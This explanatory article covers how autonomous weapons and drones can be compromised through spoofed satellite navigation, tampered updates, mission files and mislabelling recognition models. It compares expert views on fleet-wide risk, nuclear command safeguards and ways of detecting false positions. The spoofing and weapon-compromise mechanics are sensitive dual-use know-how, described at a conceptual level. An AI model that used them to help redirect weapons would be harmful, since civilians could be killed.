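# Hacking of autonomous weapons and the risk to civilians and nuclear stability

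## Autonomous weapons, nuclear command and what counts as a hack

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without a further human decision. Since the 1970s, warships have carried radar-guided guns that can fire at incoming missiles on their own, because a sailor would react too late. Newer autonomous weapons are mostly small drones with a camera, an explosive charge and a computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

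Autonomous weapons depend on software, sensors, navigation signals and sometimes a network, and an enemy can interfere with any of these. An attacker or a plain fault might cause such a weapon to strike civilians. Nuclear forces rely on their own sensors, computers and radio links, and a problem that starts in a conventional weapon could conceivably spread to them.

A weapon system is compromised when an attacker has altered what it senses, computes or obeys. "Compromise" is a better word here than "hack", which in everyday speech means that someone has broken into a computer and now controls it. That meaning is too narrow for weapons, because an enemy who transmits a false position to a drone may cause it to hit the wrong street without ever getting inside its computer. The definition of compromise is broad enough to include a plywood tank that fools a camera, although armies were building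 decoys long before software existed.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Most discussions start from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) noted that this includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they don't have to wait for the operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new definition dropped the word "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator".

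The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses almost the same words. The ICRC (2026) argues that because an activated weapon strikes when something in its surroundings matches a general target profile, the user cannot know in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where. A UN group of government experts settled on similar wording in September 2026.

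Under this definition, whether a weapon is autonomous depends almost entirely on whether it selects its own targets. A cruise missile that flies to fixed coordinates needs no help after launch, but it falls outside the definition because a planner chose the target. A remotely operated weapon is one whose targets a person chooses over a data link, usually by watching live video.

Many real weapons are only partly autonomous. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that includes finding and identifying possible targets, ranking them, timing the shot and homing in. Engineers can automate much of that sequence and still leave the choice of target to a person. The Pentagon calls such weapons "semi-autonomous". Academics more often refer to a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't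 Need an Overhaul* matches the first term roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to supervised autonomous ones.

The directive also excludes mines, even though a mine needs no human to attack whatever sets it off. It excludes cyber weapons too, along with munitions that an operator steers by wire or laser.

Remotely operated and autonomous weapons pose different problems for an attacker. An attacker can try to jam or hijack a remotely operated drone's link, but the pilot may notice that the picture looks wrong. An autonomous drone may have no link to attack, but if false data gets past its sensors and software, no human is there to catch the error before the drone strikes.

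### One attack drone, from planning to impact

Following a single flight helps show where bad data can get in. The drone in this example combines parts found on the cheap one-way attack drones now flying in Ukraine, though no single model has all of them.

Before a drone flies, someone writes a mission file on a planning computer. The file holds the route, the target area, often terrain images, and the kinds of object that count as targets. If the file is wrong, the drone can attack the wrong place even when it works perfectly.

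Before launch, the drone may also receive new software or a new target-recognition model through an update system. These systems deserve scrutiny because one bad update can reach every drone in a unit. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a Russian example called Mushtra-E. It takes in new imagery, checks it, retrains the recognition network and sends the result back to the aircraft. Its makers restrict it to data from the user's own aircraft, partly for security.

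In flight, the drone has to determine its position. A satellite navigation receiver calculates position and time by comparing the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Those signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so an enemy can jam them by drowning them in noise, or spoof them by transmitting false signals that the receiver accepts as real.

The inertial sensors need no outside signal. They measure acceleration and rotation, and the flight computer adds up the measurements to estimate how far the drone has moved. The estimate drifts because measurement errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error *b* produces a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*. If a cheap sensor is off by a thousandth of the Earth's gravity, the estimate is wrong by about 18 metres after one minute and about 1.8 kilometres after ten.

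So designers add other navigation references. A camera can compare the ground below with stored terrain images, and a laser altimeter can measure height. In October 2026, *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (Laichter, 2026) reported that Ukrainian researchers had found a magnetometer, which measures the Earth's magnetic field, in the wreck of a Russian Geran long-range drone. The researchers suspected that it could keep the drone on course under jamming, but they were still working out its purpose.

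The data link, if there is one, carries video from the drone and commands to it. It may be a direct radio channel, a mobile-phone connection, a thin optical cable that unspools behind the drone, or a mesh network in which drones relay one another's signals. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, reported mesh links and cameras on the long-range drones that Russia launches at Kyiv.

Near the target, a recognition model takes over. This is usually a neural network trained on labelled pictures. It draws boxes around objects in each video frame and gives each box a label, such as "truck", and a score between 0 and 1. The software treats any object that scores above a threshold set by the designer as a candidate target. Lowering the threshold makes the drone attack more things that are not targets, while raising it makes the drone miss more real ones. No setting removes both errors,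 and the best setting for summer fields may work poorly in snow.

The fuze and the abort function come last. The fuze keeps the charge safe until the drone is well clear of its launch crew, then detonates it on contact, at a given height or after a delay. It also depends on sensor readings, though simpler ones. The abort function ends the attack when an operator sends a command or an onboard rule is triggered, for instance because the drone has left its permitted area or run out of time. A drone without a data link has only the onboard rule, which relies on the same navigation estimate that an attacker may already have corrupted.

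These points of entry make up the weapon's attack surface, meaning every place where an attacker can feed it data or commands. An attacker must be within radio range to use some of them, but may be able to reach others, such as the planning computer and the update system, from far beyond the battlefield.

### Five outcomes

Whatever the route in, the results fall into five groups.

| Outcome | What has gone wrong | Example |
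|---|---|---|
| Disabled | The weapon no longer works | The flight computer crashes and the drone falls |
| Blinded | The weapon works but has lost an input | Jamming cuts off satellite navigation or the data link |
| Misled about position | The computed position is false | Spoofed signals shift the drone's estimate by a kilometre |
| Misled about targets | The recognition model gives the wrong label | The model labels a bus as a military truck |
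| Taken over | An attacker can give the weapon commands | An intruder on the data link sends a new destination |

Only the last of these is a takeover, which is what most people picture when they hear that someone has hacked a weapon. But redirection, making a weapon go to or strike something its user did not intend, does not require a takeover, because a false position or a false label can be enough.

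The order of the rows is a poor guide to how many people get hurt. A drone disabled over a city still comes down somewhere with its explosives. The harm from a blinded drone depends almost entirely on what its designer programmed it to do next. It could circle, turn back, or carry on towards the last known target with worsening navigation. Two drones jammed in the same way can therefore behave very differently, and the designer may have deliberately chosen the more dangerous behaviour to make sure the attack went ahead.

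All of this except a takeover can also happen without an enemy. Batteries die, clouds hide the ground and recognition models mislabel things. The 2012 version of the directive, in a passage reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists human error, malfunctions and coding errors alongside enemy cyberattack. All of them can lead to an unintended engagement, an attack on people or objects that the user did not mean to attack. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 missed the propane tanks it was heading for because it failed to get round a building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

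Hacks are still worth distinguishing from accidental faults, because an attacker can choose when to strike and can repeat what works. Suppose an army has 100 drones, each with a 1% chance of failing because of an independent, random fault. On average one drone fails, and the chance that all of them fail together is negligible. Now suppose all 100 run the same flawed software, and the enemy has a 1% chance of finding the flaw and using it on the whole fleet. The average is still one drone, but there is now a 1% chance of losing control of all 100 at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. An ordinary bug can also cause one if some condition triggers it in every drone on the same day, but an attacker can deliberately search for that condition.

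### What is flying in late 2026

Most of the drones that kill people in Ukraine are not autonomous weapons under these definitions. Some armies have even come to rely more on drones steered by people. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that human-steered drones on optical cable, which give off no radio signal to jam, had risen from about a fifth to 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses.

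Machine vision is common in drones, but mostly for the final part of an attack. Russia's Molniya, a foam-and-plywood drone that first sold for around $300, has it as standard. The operator picks a target on the video, the software locks on, and the drone finishes the attack even if jamming then cuts the link. CSIS counted about 2,200 reported launches of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting in The New York Times, likewise reports that until now armies have used machine vision at scale only after an operator has chosen the target. Russia is testing drones that attack without an operator choosing the target around Zaporizhzhia, and Ukraine is doing the same in occupied Crimea.

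The best-documented candidate for a true autonomous weapon is a Russian drone called the V2U. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms over 40 to 60 kilometres, or more than 100 with a petrol engine. Russia has published nothing useful about how it works, so outsiders have learned about it mainly from wrecks.

Laichter describes how researchers at one Ukrainian defence ministry institution do this sort of work. They document a drone's basic features, take it apart, trace the components to their makers, and reconstruct what each part contributed to the flight. They are usually behind, because a countermeasure takes them four to six months and Russia can introduce another change after two or three.

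It was unclear from the first V2U drones found whether they flew autonomously or under a pilot's control. In June 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025), Ukraine's Defence Intelligence listed a GPS module, a camera and an American computing module, the Nvidia Jetson Orin, and assumed that the drone navigated by comparing camera images with stored terrain photographs. But the drone also had a mobile-phone modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian operator, so a Russian pilot could have flown it over Ukraine's own phone network. CSIS reports that the V2Us Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem and no other means of outside communication.

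If a drone has nothing on board that can receive a command, nobody chose its target in flight. That alone does not make it autonomous, since many older missiles have no link either and fly to a point that someone picked beforehand. Investigators must also show that the drone has the hardware and software to pick out targets itself. As evidence of this, CSIS points to the Jetson module and a trained copy of YOLOv5, a widely used object-detection network. It also cites the drones' behavior. In May 2025, a group of seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after coming across a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together.

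The case is decent but uneven. It is hard to rule out a remote pilot in the May 2025 incident, which looks like the most striking evidence. The incident took place months before the first V2Us without a modem were found, and those recovered in June and July still had one. The Jetson module proves little by itself. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that many defence companies use Jetson computers, and The Insider reports one in a new Russian cruise missile. CSIS writes that the V2U's software works from contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", which is odd because YOLOv5 assigns objects to classes. The suggestion that the drones keep formation by recognising marks on one another's wings is an inference from pictures, as CSIS admits.

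The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, an earlier and more sceptical assessment, said that drones with machine learning still needed general guidance from an operator, and generally some communication too. Drones have since been found without a modem, so the point about communication is out of date. The point about guidance still partly holds, because someone decides where to send the drone and what it should look for.

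There is more direct evidence for some of the Molniya drones that Russia has tested over Zaporizhzhia. Meduza reports that they had cameras but no antennas, and that the group that attacked in July 2026 emitted no radio signals. One computing module was also unencrypted, so Ukrainian examiners could see the stored terrain images and code showing which kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise.

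CSIS's description of the V2U as "likely" fully autonomous seems about right for the versions from late 2025 onwards. Wreckage is poor evidence of how often those drones choose correctly.

### Warning, decision, order, delivery

Nuclear weapons are controlled through a very different system, called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It consists of the people and equipment that warn of an attack, support the decision on whether to use nuclear weapons, and transmit the order. The details vary by country and some states reveal very little, so what follows mostly describes the American system, which has four steps.

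The first is warning, in which satellites detect the heat of missile engines and ground radars then track any incoming objects. Duty officers have only minutes to judge whether the signals are real. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and a missile from a nearby submarine can take much less.

The next step is the decision to use nuclear weapons, which in the United States belongs to the president alone. The president normally confers with military commanders and advisers but does not need their consent. In February 2026 a senior US defence official restated the policy that a human takes part in every decision about using nuclear weapons. Under that policy, US nuclear weapons are not autonomous weapons, no matter how much of the surrounding system is automated.

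The president then gives the order, proving his or her identity with a code. A command centre turns the decision into a short coded message, which goes out over several separate channels, including aircraft that can relay it if an attack has destroyed the centres on the ground. Crews check that the message is genuine by comparing it with codes they already hold.

Most of the well-known precautions apply to delivery, the last step. Many weapons have coded locks, which the US military calls permissive action links. Without the right code the arming circuit won't work, and too many wrong guesses can disable the weapon. The two-person rule means nobody is ever alone with a weapon or able to launch one alone. In an American missile silo complex, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another bunker must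 do the same.

An attacker who wanted to fire a nuclear missile would have to get past all of these safeguards, many of which are physical by design. But the locks and the second key guard only against a launch that nobody with authority ordered. They offer no protection if the president gives a genuine order because of a false warning, which can come from a faulty part as easily as from an intruder.

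## Three views of how much hacking matters

Almost everyone who writes about weapons security accepts that weapons software has flaws an enemy could use, but they disagree about how much harm would follow. Some security analysts, and most campaigners against autonomous weapons, think autonomy multiplies the harm. Armed forces and drone makers tend to treat hacking as an engineering problem, and some think autonomy helps to solve it. Sceptics, including several scholars of cyber conflict, doubt that attackers will often manage to steer a weapon. They worry more about ordinary faults and about owners who misuse working weapons.

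### The same flaw in every weapon

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives the fullest version of the argument that autonomy multiplies the damage. Scharre, a former Pentagon adviser on unmanned systems who was then at CNAS, leaves law and ethics aside. He assumes the weapon behaves properly under most conditions and asks what happens when it doesn't, compared with a similar weapon that needs a person to approve each target.

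Scharre separates the probability of a failure from its consequences. He measures the consequences by "damage potential", the harm a weapon could do before someone corrects it or it stops by itself. This depends on the warhead, the kind of target, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can roam and how long a person takes to step in. Autonomy mostly lengthens that delay. Scharre grants that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but it could still be more dangerous if each failure does far more damage.

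He illustrates this with weapons that attack radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew fires it at a radar they already know or suspect is there. The Harpy, a drone that searches a wide area and dives into any enemy radar it finds, can stay up for more than two and a half hours. If the seekers in both began to mistake civilian objects for military radars, a HARM could hit a wrong target only within the small area its seeker covers during its short flight, and the crew could decide not to fire another. A Harpy would have much more time and a much larger area in which to find a wrong target, and its user might be unable to recall the ones already in the air.

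Still, a faulty Harpy can make only one bad attack, because it destroys itself in the attack. Scharre worries more about a hypothetical drone that carries several missiles and flies home. If a person approved each shot, that person could halt the drone after the first mistake. Without that check, it could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

The problem is worse for fleets, because weapons running identical software can all make the same mistake at once. Human soldiers also kill the wrong people, but their mistakes vary, and thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one on the same day. Scharre adds that people can refuse orders. A soldier who gets a radio order to attack friendly forces will probably suspect a trick, but a weapon has no wider understanding of the war to check the order against.

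Scharre retells a case from the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo that shows how it can help to have a person guiding a weapon. Two American F-15Es set out to destroy a Serbian radar with a weapon that an officer on the aircraft steers using a camera in the weapon's nose. One crew launched on coordinates from the air operations centre. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape later showed a church and nothing that could be positively identified as a radar.

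A compromised planning computer might produce wrong coordinates like these, although nobody had hacked anything in this case. A weapon that relied on the coordinates alone would probably have hit the church. But the officer could save it only because he had a working video link, which an enemy can jam.

Scharre doesn't think testing can remove the problem. He cites studies that found a software industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 with rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave about 2,000 errors. Most bugs are useless to an attacker, but one exploitable bug may be enough for an attack.

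Scharre's other argument is about speed. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the main US share index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes, and automated trading at the very least made the fall worse. Regulators responded with automatic halts to trading when prices drop too fast. Scharre points out that wars have no regulator who can call a halt.

In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Vignard worries that an attacker could deliberately set off that kind of runaway reaction between weapons. But much of her paper concerns detection. If a weapon is out of contact, its users have no good way to know whether someone has compromised it. A long mission also gives an enemy more time to find a flaw and makes it harder for the owner to fix one. Vignard quotes an estimate that software flaws go ten months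 on average before anyone discovers and patches them. The Heartbleed bug was present in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years.

She also argues that learning systems can make hacking harder to detect. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat a champion partly with a move that experts called non-human. Militaries may want that kind of inventiveness, but operators who get used to strange and clever behaviour from weapons will find it harder to tell when it is a sign of a fault or an intruder.

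Giving different weapons different software might limit the shared-flaw problem. Vignard sees a drawback, because varied systems are harder to test together and may interact in ways that nobody planned. An army therefore has to give up some protection against fleet-wide failure to get weapons that work together. After a single successful attack, the owner might have to ground every weapon of that type while investigators worked out whether a malfunction, a human error or an enemy was to blame.

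### From describing the risk to banning the weapon

Neither Scharre nor Vignard concludes that states should ban autonomous weapons. Scharre wants people to keep approving targets wherever communications allow it, and thinks only a very high military need would justify doing without that approval. He sees little use for autonomous weapons that hunt people, but he recommends shared international norms. In a later interview, Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, he was still asking what constraints the United States, Russia and China might all accept. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) went further and rejected any ban based on the limits of current technology, since the technology might improve. Vignard mostly asks governments to bring more computer scientists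 into the talks.

Campaigners cite the same risk as one reason for new law. Stop Killer Robots' *Military and killer robots* warns that sophisticated hacking could allow a "complete takeover", including the release of weapons. The coalition wants to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, but it doesn't object to weapons under meaningful human control. In Stanford CIS's *Why killer robots ‘must be stopped’*, Peter Asaro, a spokesman for the campaign, lists hacking, spoofing and hijacking among his reasons for wanting a treaty urgently. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, calls these weapons "uniquely vulnerable to cyberattacks" in *Understanding Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) and supports international regulation.

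"Uniquely vulnerable" is too strong, because remotely operated drones also run on software and have a command link that an enemy can attack. Stop Killer Robots also bases much of its case on dependence on wireless communications, which describes remotely operated drones better than autonomous ones. Its case still partly applies to autonomous drones. It cites a 2012 test in which researchers diverted an unmanned aircraft with false GPS signals, and a drone with no data link may still use GPS.

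The case for a treaty does not depend on hacking being a serious problem. Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) bases its call on human rights, including the rights to life, privacy and remedy. Someone could also accept all of Scharre's argument and still prefer technical standards to a ban.

### Removing the radio link

The opposite view, that autonomy makes weapons safer from hackers, predates current drones. In Defense One's *Greater UAV autonomy needed* (2012), retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who had run US Air Force intelligence and surveillance, said that relying on ground operators left the links to American drones exposed. He proposed a "greater degree of autonomy" to counter hacking, but added that this would raise policy problems that a human operator mostly avoids.

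If a drone can navigate and choose targets on its own, its designers can leave out the command receiver. Without a receiver, the drone has no command link that an attacker could jam or use to send false orders.

Developers sell their weapons partly on this basis. In *HX-2*, the German company Helsing describes its 12-kilogram strike drone as immune to electronic warfare because it can search for, recognise and attack targets without a signal or a continuous data connection. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the American arms company Anduril, told GPB, a US public broadcaster, that onboard autonomy sets his drones apart. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which briefs the US Congress, reports that states opposing a ban also want weapons that can work where the enemy has cut communications.

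Helsing's description of the HX-2 as "immune" can only refer to jamming in flight. According to the company's own product page, the drone receives software updates over the air and connects to a platform that coordinates swarms, and Helsing promises that a human stays in or on the loop for all critical decisions. All of these require some kind of communication channel. Helsing may well have secured those channels properly, but resistance to jamming would not protect the drone from a bad update installed before the flight.

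Luckey's safeguards raise a similar difficulty. In CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*, he says that all of Anduril's weapons have a "kill switch" that lets a person intervene. He also describes a submarine that could carry out a months-long mission without communicating. A remote kill switch works only if a signal reaches it, so the submarine's owner either keeps a communication link that an enemy may try to use, or accepts that nobody can stop the submarine for long periods.

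Designers can partly solve this problem by building a receiver that accepts only an authenticated order to abort. If an attacker forges that order, the weapon wastes its flight, which is usually much better than attacking the wrong target. The enemy can still jam the abort order, so the weapon also needs an onboard rule.

Scharre anticipated the argument for cutting the link and was not persuaded by it. Cutting the link closes one route for hackers, he says, but malware can still arrive during maintenance, for instance on a USB stick, and the owner gives up any chance of taking back control. He calls choosing full autonomy out of fear of hackers "a strange choice", because it could make a compromise modestly less likely but far more damaging.

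*U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the US government's official position, treats the takeover of an autonomous weapon as a hazard to design against and does not estimate how likely it is. The document addresses eleven principles that a UN expert group had agreed, one of which asks states to consider hacking and data spoofing when they develop or buy such weapons. It cites Directive 3000.09, which requires designers to include safeties, anti-tamper mechanisms and information assurance (protection of the system's data) in case the weapon makes an unintended engagement or falls under someone else's control.

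An earlier American paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), has a better answer to Scharre. It proposes that weapons destroy or deactivate themselves when something goes wrong or a time limit expires. US policy already requires an autonomous weapon to finish an attack within the period its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. A timer needs no radio link, so in principle it can limit the damage without giving an attacker a new way in. But it offers no protection if software that the attacker might have altered can interfere with it.

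The 2018 paper also argues that autonomy will save civilians by making weapons more accurate. Its example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs brought it down. This is good evidence for guided weapons, but it only weakly supports letting weapons choose targets, because people had chosen the bridge.

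Supporters of autonomy inside the Pentagon have made some of these criticisms too. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the department, urged more autonomy in 2012. But according to FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, the board also warned that current designs could be brittle and that more autonomous platforms had new ways to fail, some of which had already shown up in friendly-fire deaths. It thought the vulnerability of unmanned systems had received relatively little attention.

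### Why takeover might stay rare

The sceptics start from what digital attacks have achieved so far. Vignard's main example of an attacker using software to damage machinery is Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site. Jon Lindsay drew nearly the opposite lesson from it in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). He argued that the operation's complexity favoured strong states over weak ones, and that it showed attack to be harder, and defence more feasible, than people had assumed.

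Lennart Maschmeyer generalised the point in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), which examined cyber operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. He argues that attackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control. Attackers who rush tend to achieve less or lose control of the effects, and a large, precisely controlled effect usually takes a lot of time.

The logic carries over fairly well to autonomous weapons, although neither scholar was writing about them. To make a drone strike one particular building, an attacker needs precise control of a weapon that may be in the air for less than an hour. Making it crash or lose its way takes far less control and may also be what the attacker wants. Erik Gartzke, in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), argued that digital attacks mostly do temporary harm and therefore matter in war mainly when soldiers are there to exploit them. An army that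 can blind the enemy's drones for an hour before it advances gains a lot without redirecting any of them.

In *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems*, security researcher Lukasz Olejnik says weapons almost certainly contain vulnerabilities, some serious. But an attacker also needs access to the system, and getting it is "far from simple". Olejnik cites a report from Saint-Cyr, the French military academy, which says that designers give weapons very few points of access and use unusual technology that outsiders don't know well. He still worries about the supply chain, where someone could tamper with a part before the weapon reaches its owner. The Defense Science Board has mentioned incidents that may have been failed attempts to do this to critical American weapons.

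The point about unusual technology is weaker for cheap drones. Anyone can buy the V2U's Nvidia module or download YOLOv5, so an attacker can practise on the same parts. Practising on the computers in a fighter jet is much harder.

Sceptics also argue that other dangers deserve more attention. *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 report by CNA, a research organisation that works mainly for the US military, found little real risk behind commonly voiced fears. It said that critics either misjudged the technology or forgot that a weapon is one part of a larger process for using force. CNA was more concerned about operators who trust the technology too much and tests that can't properly evaluate it. The report is weak evidence about hacking, though, because several of the fears it dismissed were about "general AI". It also predates drones like the V2U, so its view of the technology needs updating.

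The evidence is stronger for ordinary errors than for hacking, because errors have clearly killed people. The Zaporizhzhia deaths of July 2026 can be explained without a hack. Misuse is even simpler, because a commander who wants to kill civilians can give an autonomous weapon civilian targets, and its security will then protect the attack from hackers. Luckey, who is not sceptical about autonomy, told CBS News he was far more worried about "evil people with mediocre advances in technology" than about AI turning on humanity.

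The historical record may be a poor guide because there have been few autonomous weapons to attack, and a large fleet with one shared flaw would be a more attractive target than the scattered systems of the past. Maschmeyer's trade-off also assumes that the attacker wants control, but a group that wanted to frighten a city and didn't care who died could do so with very little control.

### The fleet calculation

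Invented numbers make the disagreement easier to see. Suppose an attacker has already compromised some drones in a way that makes them attack the wrong things. Then:

expected wrongful attacks = units compromised × attacks per hour × hours until stopped

In a hypothetical case, each compromised drone finds a wrong target every half hour. Someone notices and stops the attacks by the remotely operated drones after 15 minutes. The autonomous drones have no communications link, so they continue until they run out of fuel after two and a half hours, roughly the endurance of a Harpy.

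| Illustration | Units | Attacks per hour | Hours until stopped | Result of formula | If each drone can attack only once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One remotely operated drone | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 500 remotely operated drones, shared software | 500 | 2 | 0.25 | 250 | 250 |
| 500 autonomous drones, shared software | 500 | 2 | 2.5 | 2,500 | 500 |

The last column is there because the formula leaves out ammunition. A drone that blows itself up can't attack twice, so 500 of them can make at most 500 attacks. To reach 2,500, each would have to carry five missiles.

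Going from one remotely operated drone to 500 single-use autonomous ones multiplies the expected number of wrongful attacks by 1,000, but a factor of 500 comes from the size of the fleet and its shared software. Remotely operated drones can share software too, and in a fleet of 500, removing the operators only doubles the expected number, from 250 to 500. For reusable drones with five missiles each, removing the operators increases it tenfold. Scharre's argument is therefore much stronger for large reusable drones than for the one-way drones now common in Ukraine.

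The second row may understate or overstate the harm from a hacked remotely operated fleet. If the attacker has locked the operators out, they can't stop the attacks after 15 minutes, and the harm will be closer to that in the third row. If the attacker has only falsified the target labels, many operators will look at the video and never approve the first attack.

The formula also leaves out the attacker's chance of success, which is what removing a radio link is meant to reduce. With these numbers, removing the link reduces the expected harm if it cuts the chance of a fleet-wide compromise by more than half for the single-use fleet, or by more than nine-tenths for the reusable fleet. Engineers could plausibly achieve the smaller reduction if the command link were the main way in. The larger one seems much harder to achieve while attackers can still get in through maintenance computers and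 updates.

Scharre doesn't put numbers on these probabilities, and he has good reason to be wary of such estimates. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the very low ones.

Most of the disagreement is about which number in the calculation each group would change. Scharre and Vignard expect the number of compromised units to be large, because a flaw in one weapon is probably a flaw in all of them, and they expect it to take a long time for someone to stop the attacks. Deptula and the developers would reduce the number of compromised units by removing the link through which an attacker might reach them in flight. The American government papers focus more on shortening the time, with timers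 and self-destruct mechanisms. If a timer ended every flight after 15 minutes, the autonomous fleet would make 250 wrongful attacks, the same number as the remotely operated fleet.

The sceptics would lower both the number of units and the attack rate. A false radio signal affects only the drones within range of the transmitter, so compromising all 500 probably requires access to their shared software or the system that updates it. They also think most successful attacks would leave a drone crashed or lost. A crashed drone has an attack rate of zero, although it can still kill people if it falls on a street.

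Evidence could settle a good deal of this. These are the questions that matter most:

- When attackers interfere with real weapons, can they choose where the weapon goes, or do they mostly just stop it?
- Can false images or tampered training data make a weapon pick the wrong target even when it has no radio link at all?
- How often do testers who attack real weapons get far enough to give them commands, and would the same flaw work on the rest of the fleet?
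- How quickly do people notice that a weapon is attacking the wrong things, and can they still stop it by then?
- Could an attacker, or a fault, put false information into the systems that warn of a nuclear attack, even if every nuclear weapon stayed under its owner's control?

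## Can an attacker redirect a weapon, or only stop it?

Electronic attacks have sent hundreds of armed drones off course since 2024, but none of the well-known cases proves that the attacker chose what the drone hit. This suggests that turning an enemy's drone against a particular school or hospital would be much harder than making it miss.

Most of these attacks targeted satellite navigation. A drone's owner can encrypt or omit the data link, but a satellite receiver must accept outside signals to work.

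### How a false signal moves a drone

Navigation satellites send out precise time signals from about 20,000 kilometres up, as The Durango Herald explains. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a receiver can turn each signal's delay into a distance. But if the drone's own clock is a millionth of a second out, every distance will be wrong by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite:

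measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error

The receiver needs at least four satellites because it must solve for four unknowns, the drone's three position coordinates and the clock error.

A spoofer transmits imitations of these signals with altered timing. Delaying them all equally would change only the calculated clock error. To move the calculated position, the spoofer has to give each satellite's signal a different delay while keeping all the delays consistent with a single position. The receiver then can't detect from the calculation alone that the position is wrong.

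A lot of real spoofing is cruder than this. Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said in New Scientist's *Ukraine will spoof GPS across the country to stop Russian drones* that much of it sends drones incorrect timing, which confuses them.

When spoofing does produce a believable position, the drone moves in the opposite direction to the error. Suppose a drone is flying north along the Russian side of the Estonian border, and false signals shift its calculated position 5 kilometres to the east. The autopilot steers 5 kilometres west to get back on route. The drone is now over Estonia, but its log records it as on route.

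Aiming a drone at a particular building this way is much harder. The attacker needs to know where the drone really is at every moment and where it is programmed to go. The false signals also have to keep reaching the drone until it arrives.

### Detecting a false position

Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which a spoofer can't forge without the secret key. An enemy can still jam those signals, and a receiver that then falls back on the open civilian signals can be spoofed.

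An antenna with several elements also helps because it can suppress signals from suspicious directions. Satellites are mostly high in the sky, while hostile transmitters are usually near the horizon. C4ISRNET's *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026) reports that Ukraine's newer long-range drones have such antennas, with cameras and inertial sensors as backup.

Russia fits its drones with a similar system called Kometa. *Ukraine's latest defense against Russian missiles* (Melkozerova, 2026) reports that an upgraded version defeated Ukraine's existing jammers in early 2025, and that the makers of Lima, one of those jammers, needed three months to catch up.

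A drone can also compare its satellite position with its inertial estimate, which no radio signal can alter directly. Since that estimate drifts, the designer has to allow for some disagreement. Suppose the designer allows 20 metres for ordinary satellite error, plus the most that the inertial estimate could have drifted since the last position known to be good:

alarm margin = 20 metres + ½*bt*²

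As before, *b* is the sensor's acceleration error, but *t* is now the time since the last good position. The table shows how far a false position could drift before the alarm went off. The cheap sensor is the one from the earlier example.

| Time since last good position | Cheap sensor | Sensor ten times better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 38 m | 22 m |
| 5 minutes | 460 m | 64 m |
| 10 minutes | 1.8 km | 200 m |
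| 30 minutes | 16 km | 1.6 km |

The designer could tighten the margin, but then ordinary drift would set off false alarms and the drone would throw away good satellite positions.

These numbers are simplified but about the right size. Melkozerova reports that Russian long-range weapons without satellite signals can stray by about 2 kilometres for every 100 they fly. A drone doing 180 kilometres an hour flies 100 kilometres in 33 minutes, and the better sensor in the table would drift by almost exactly 2 kilometres in that time.

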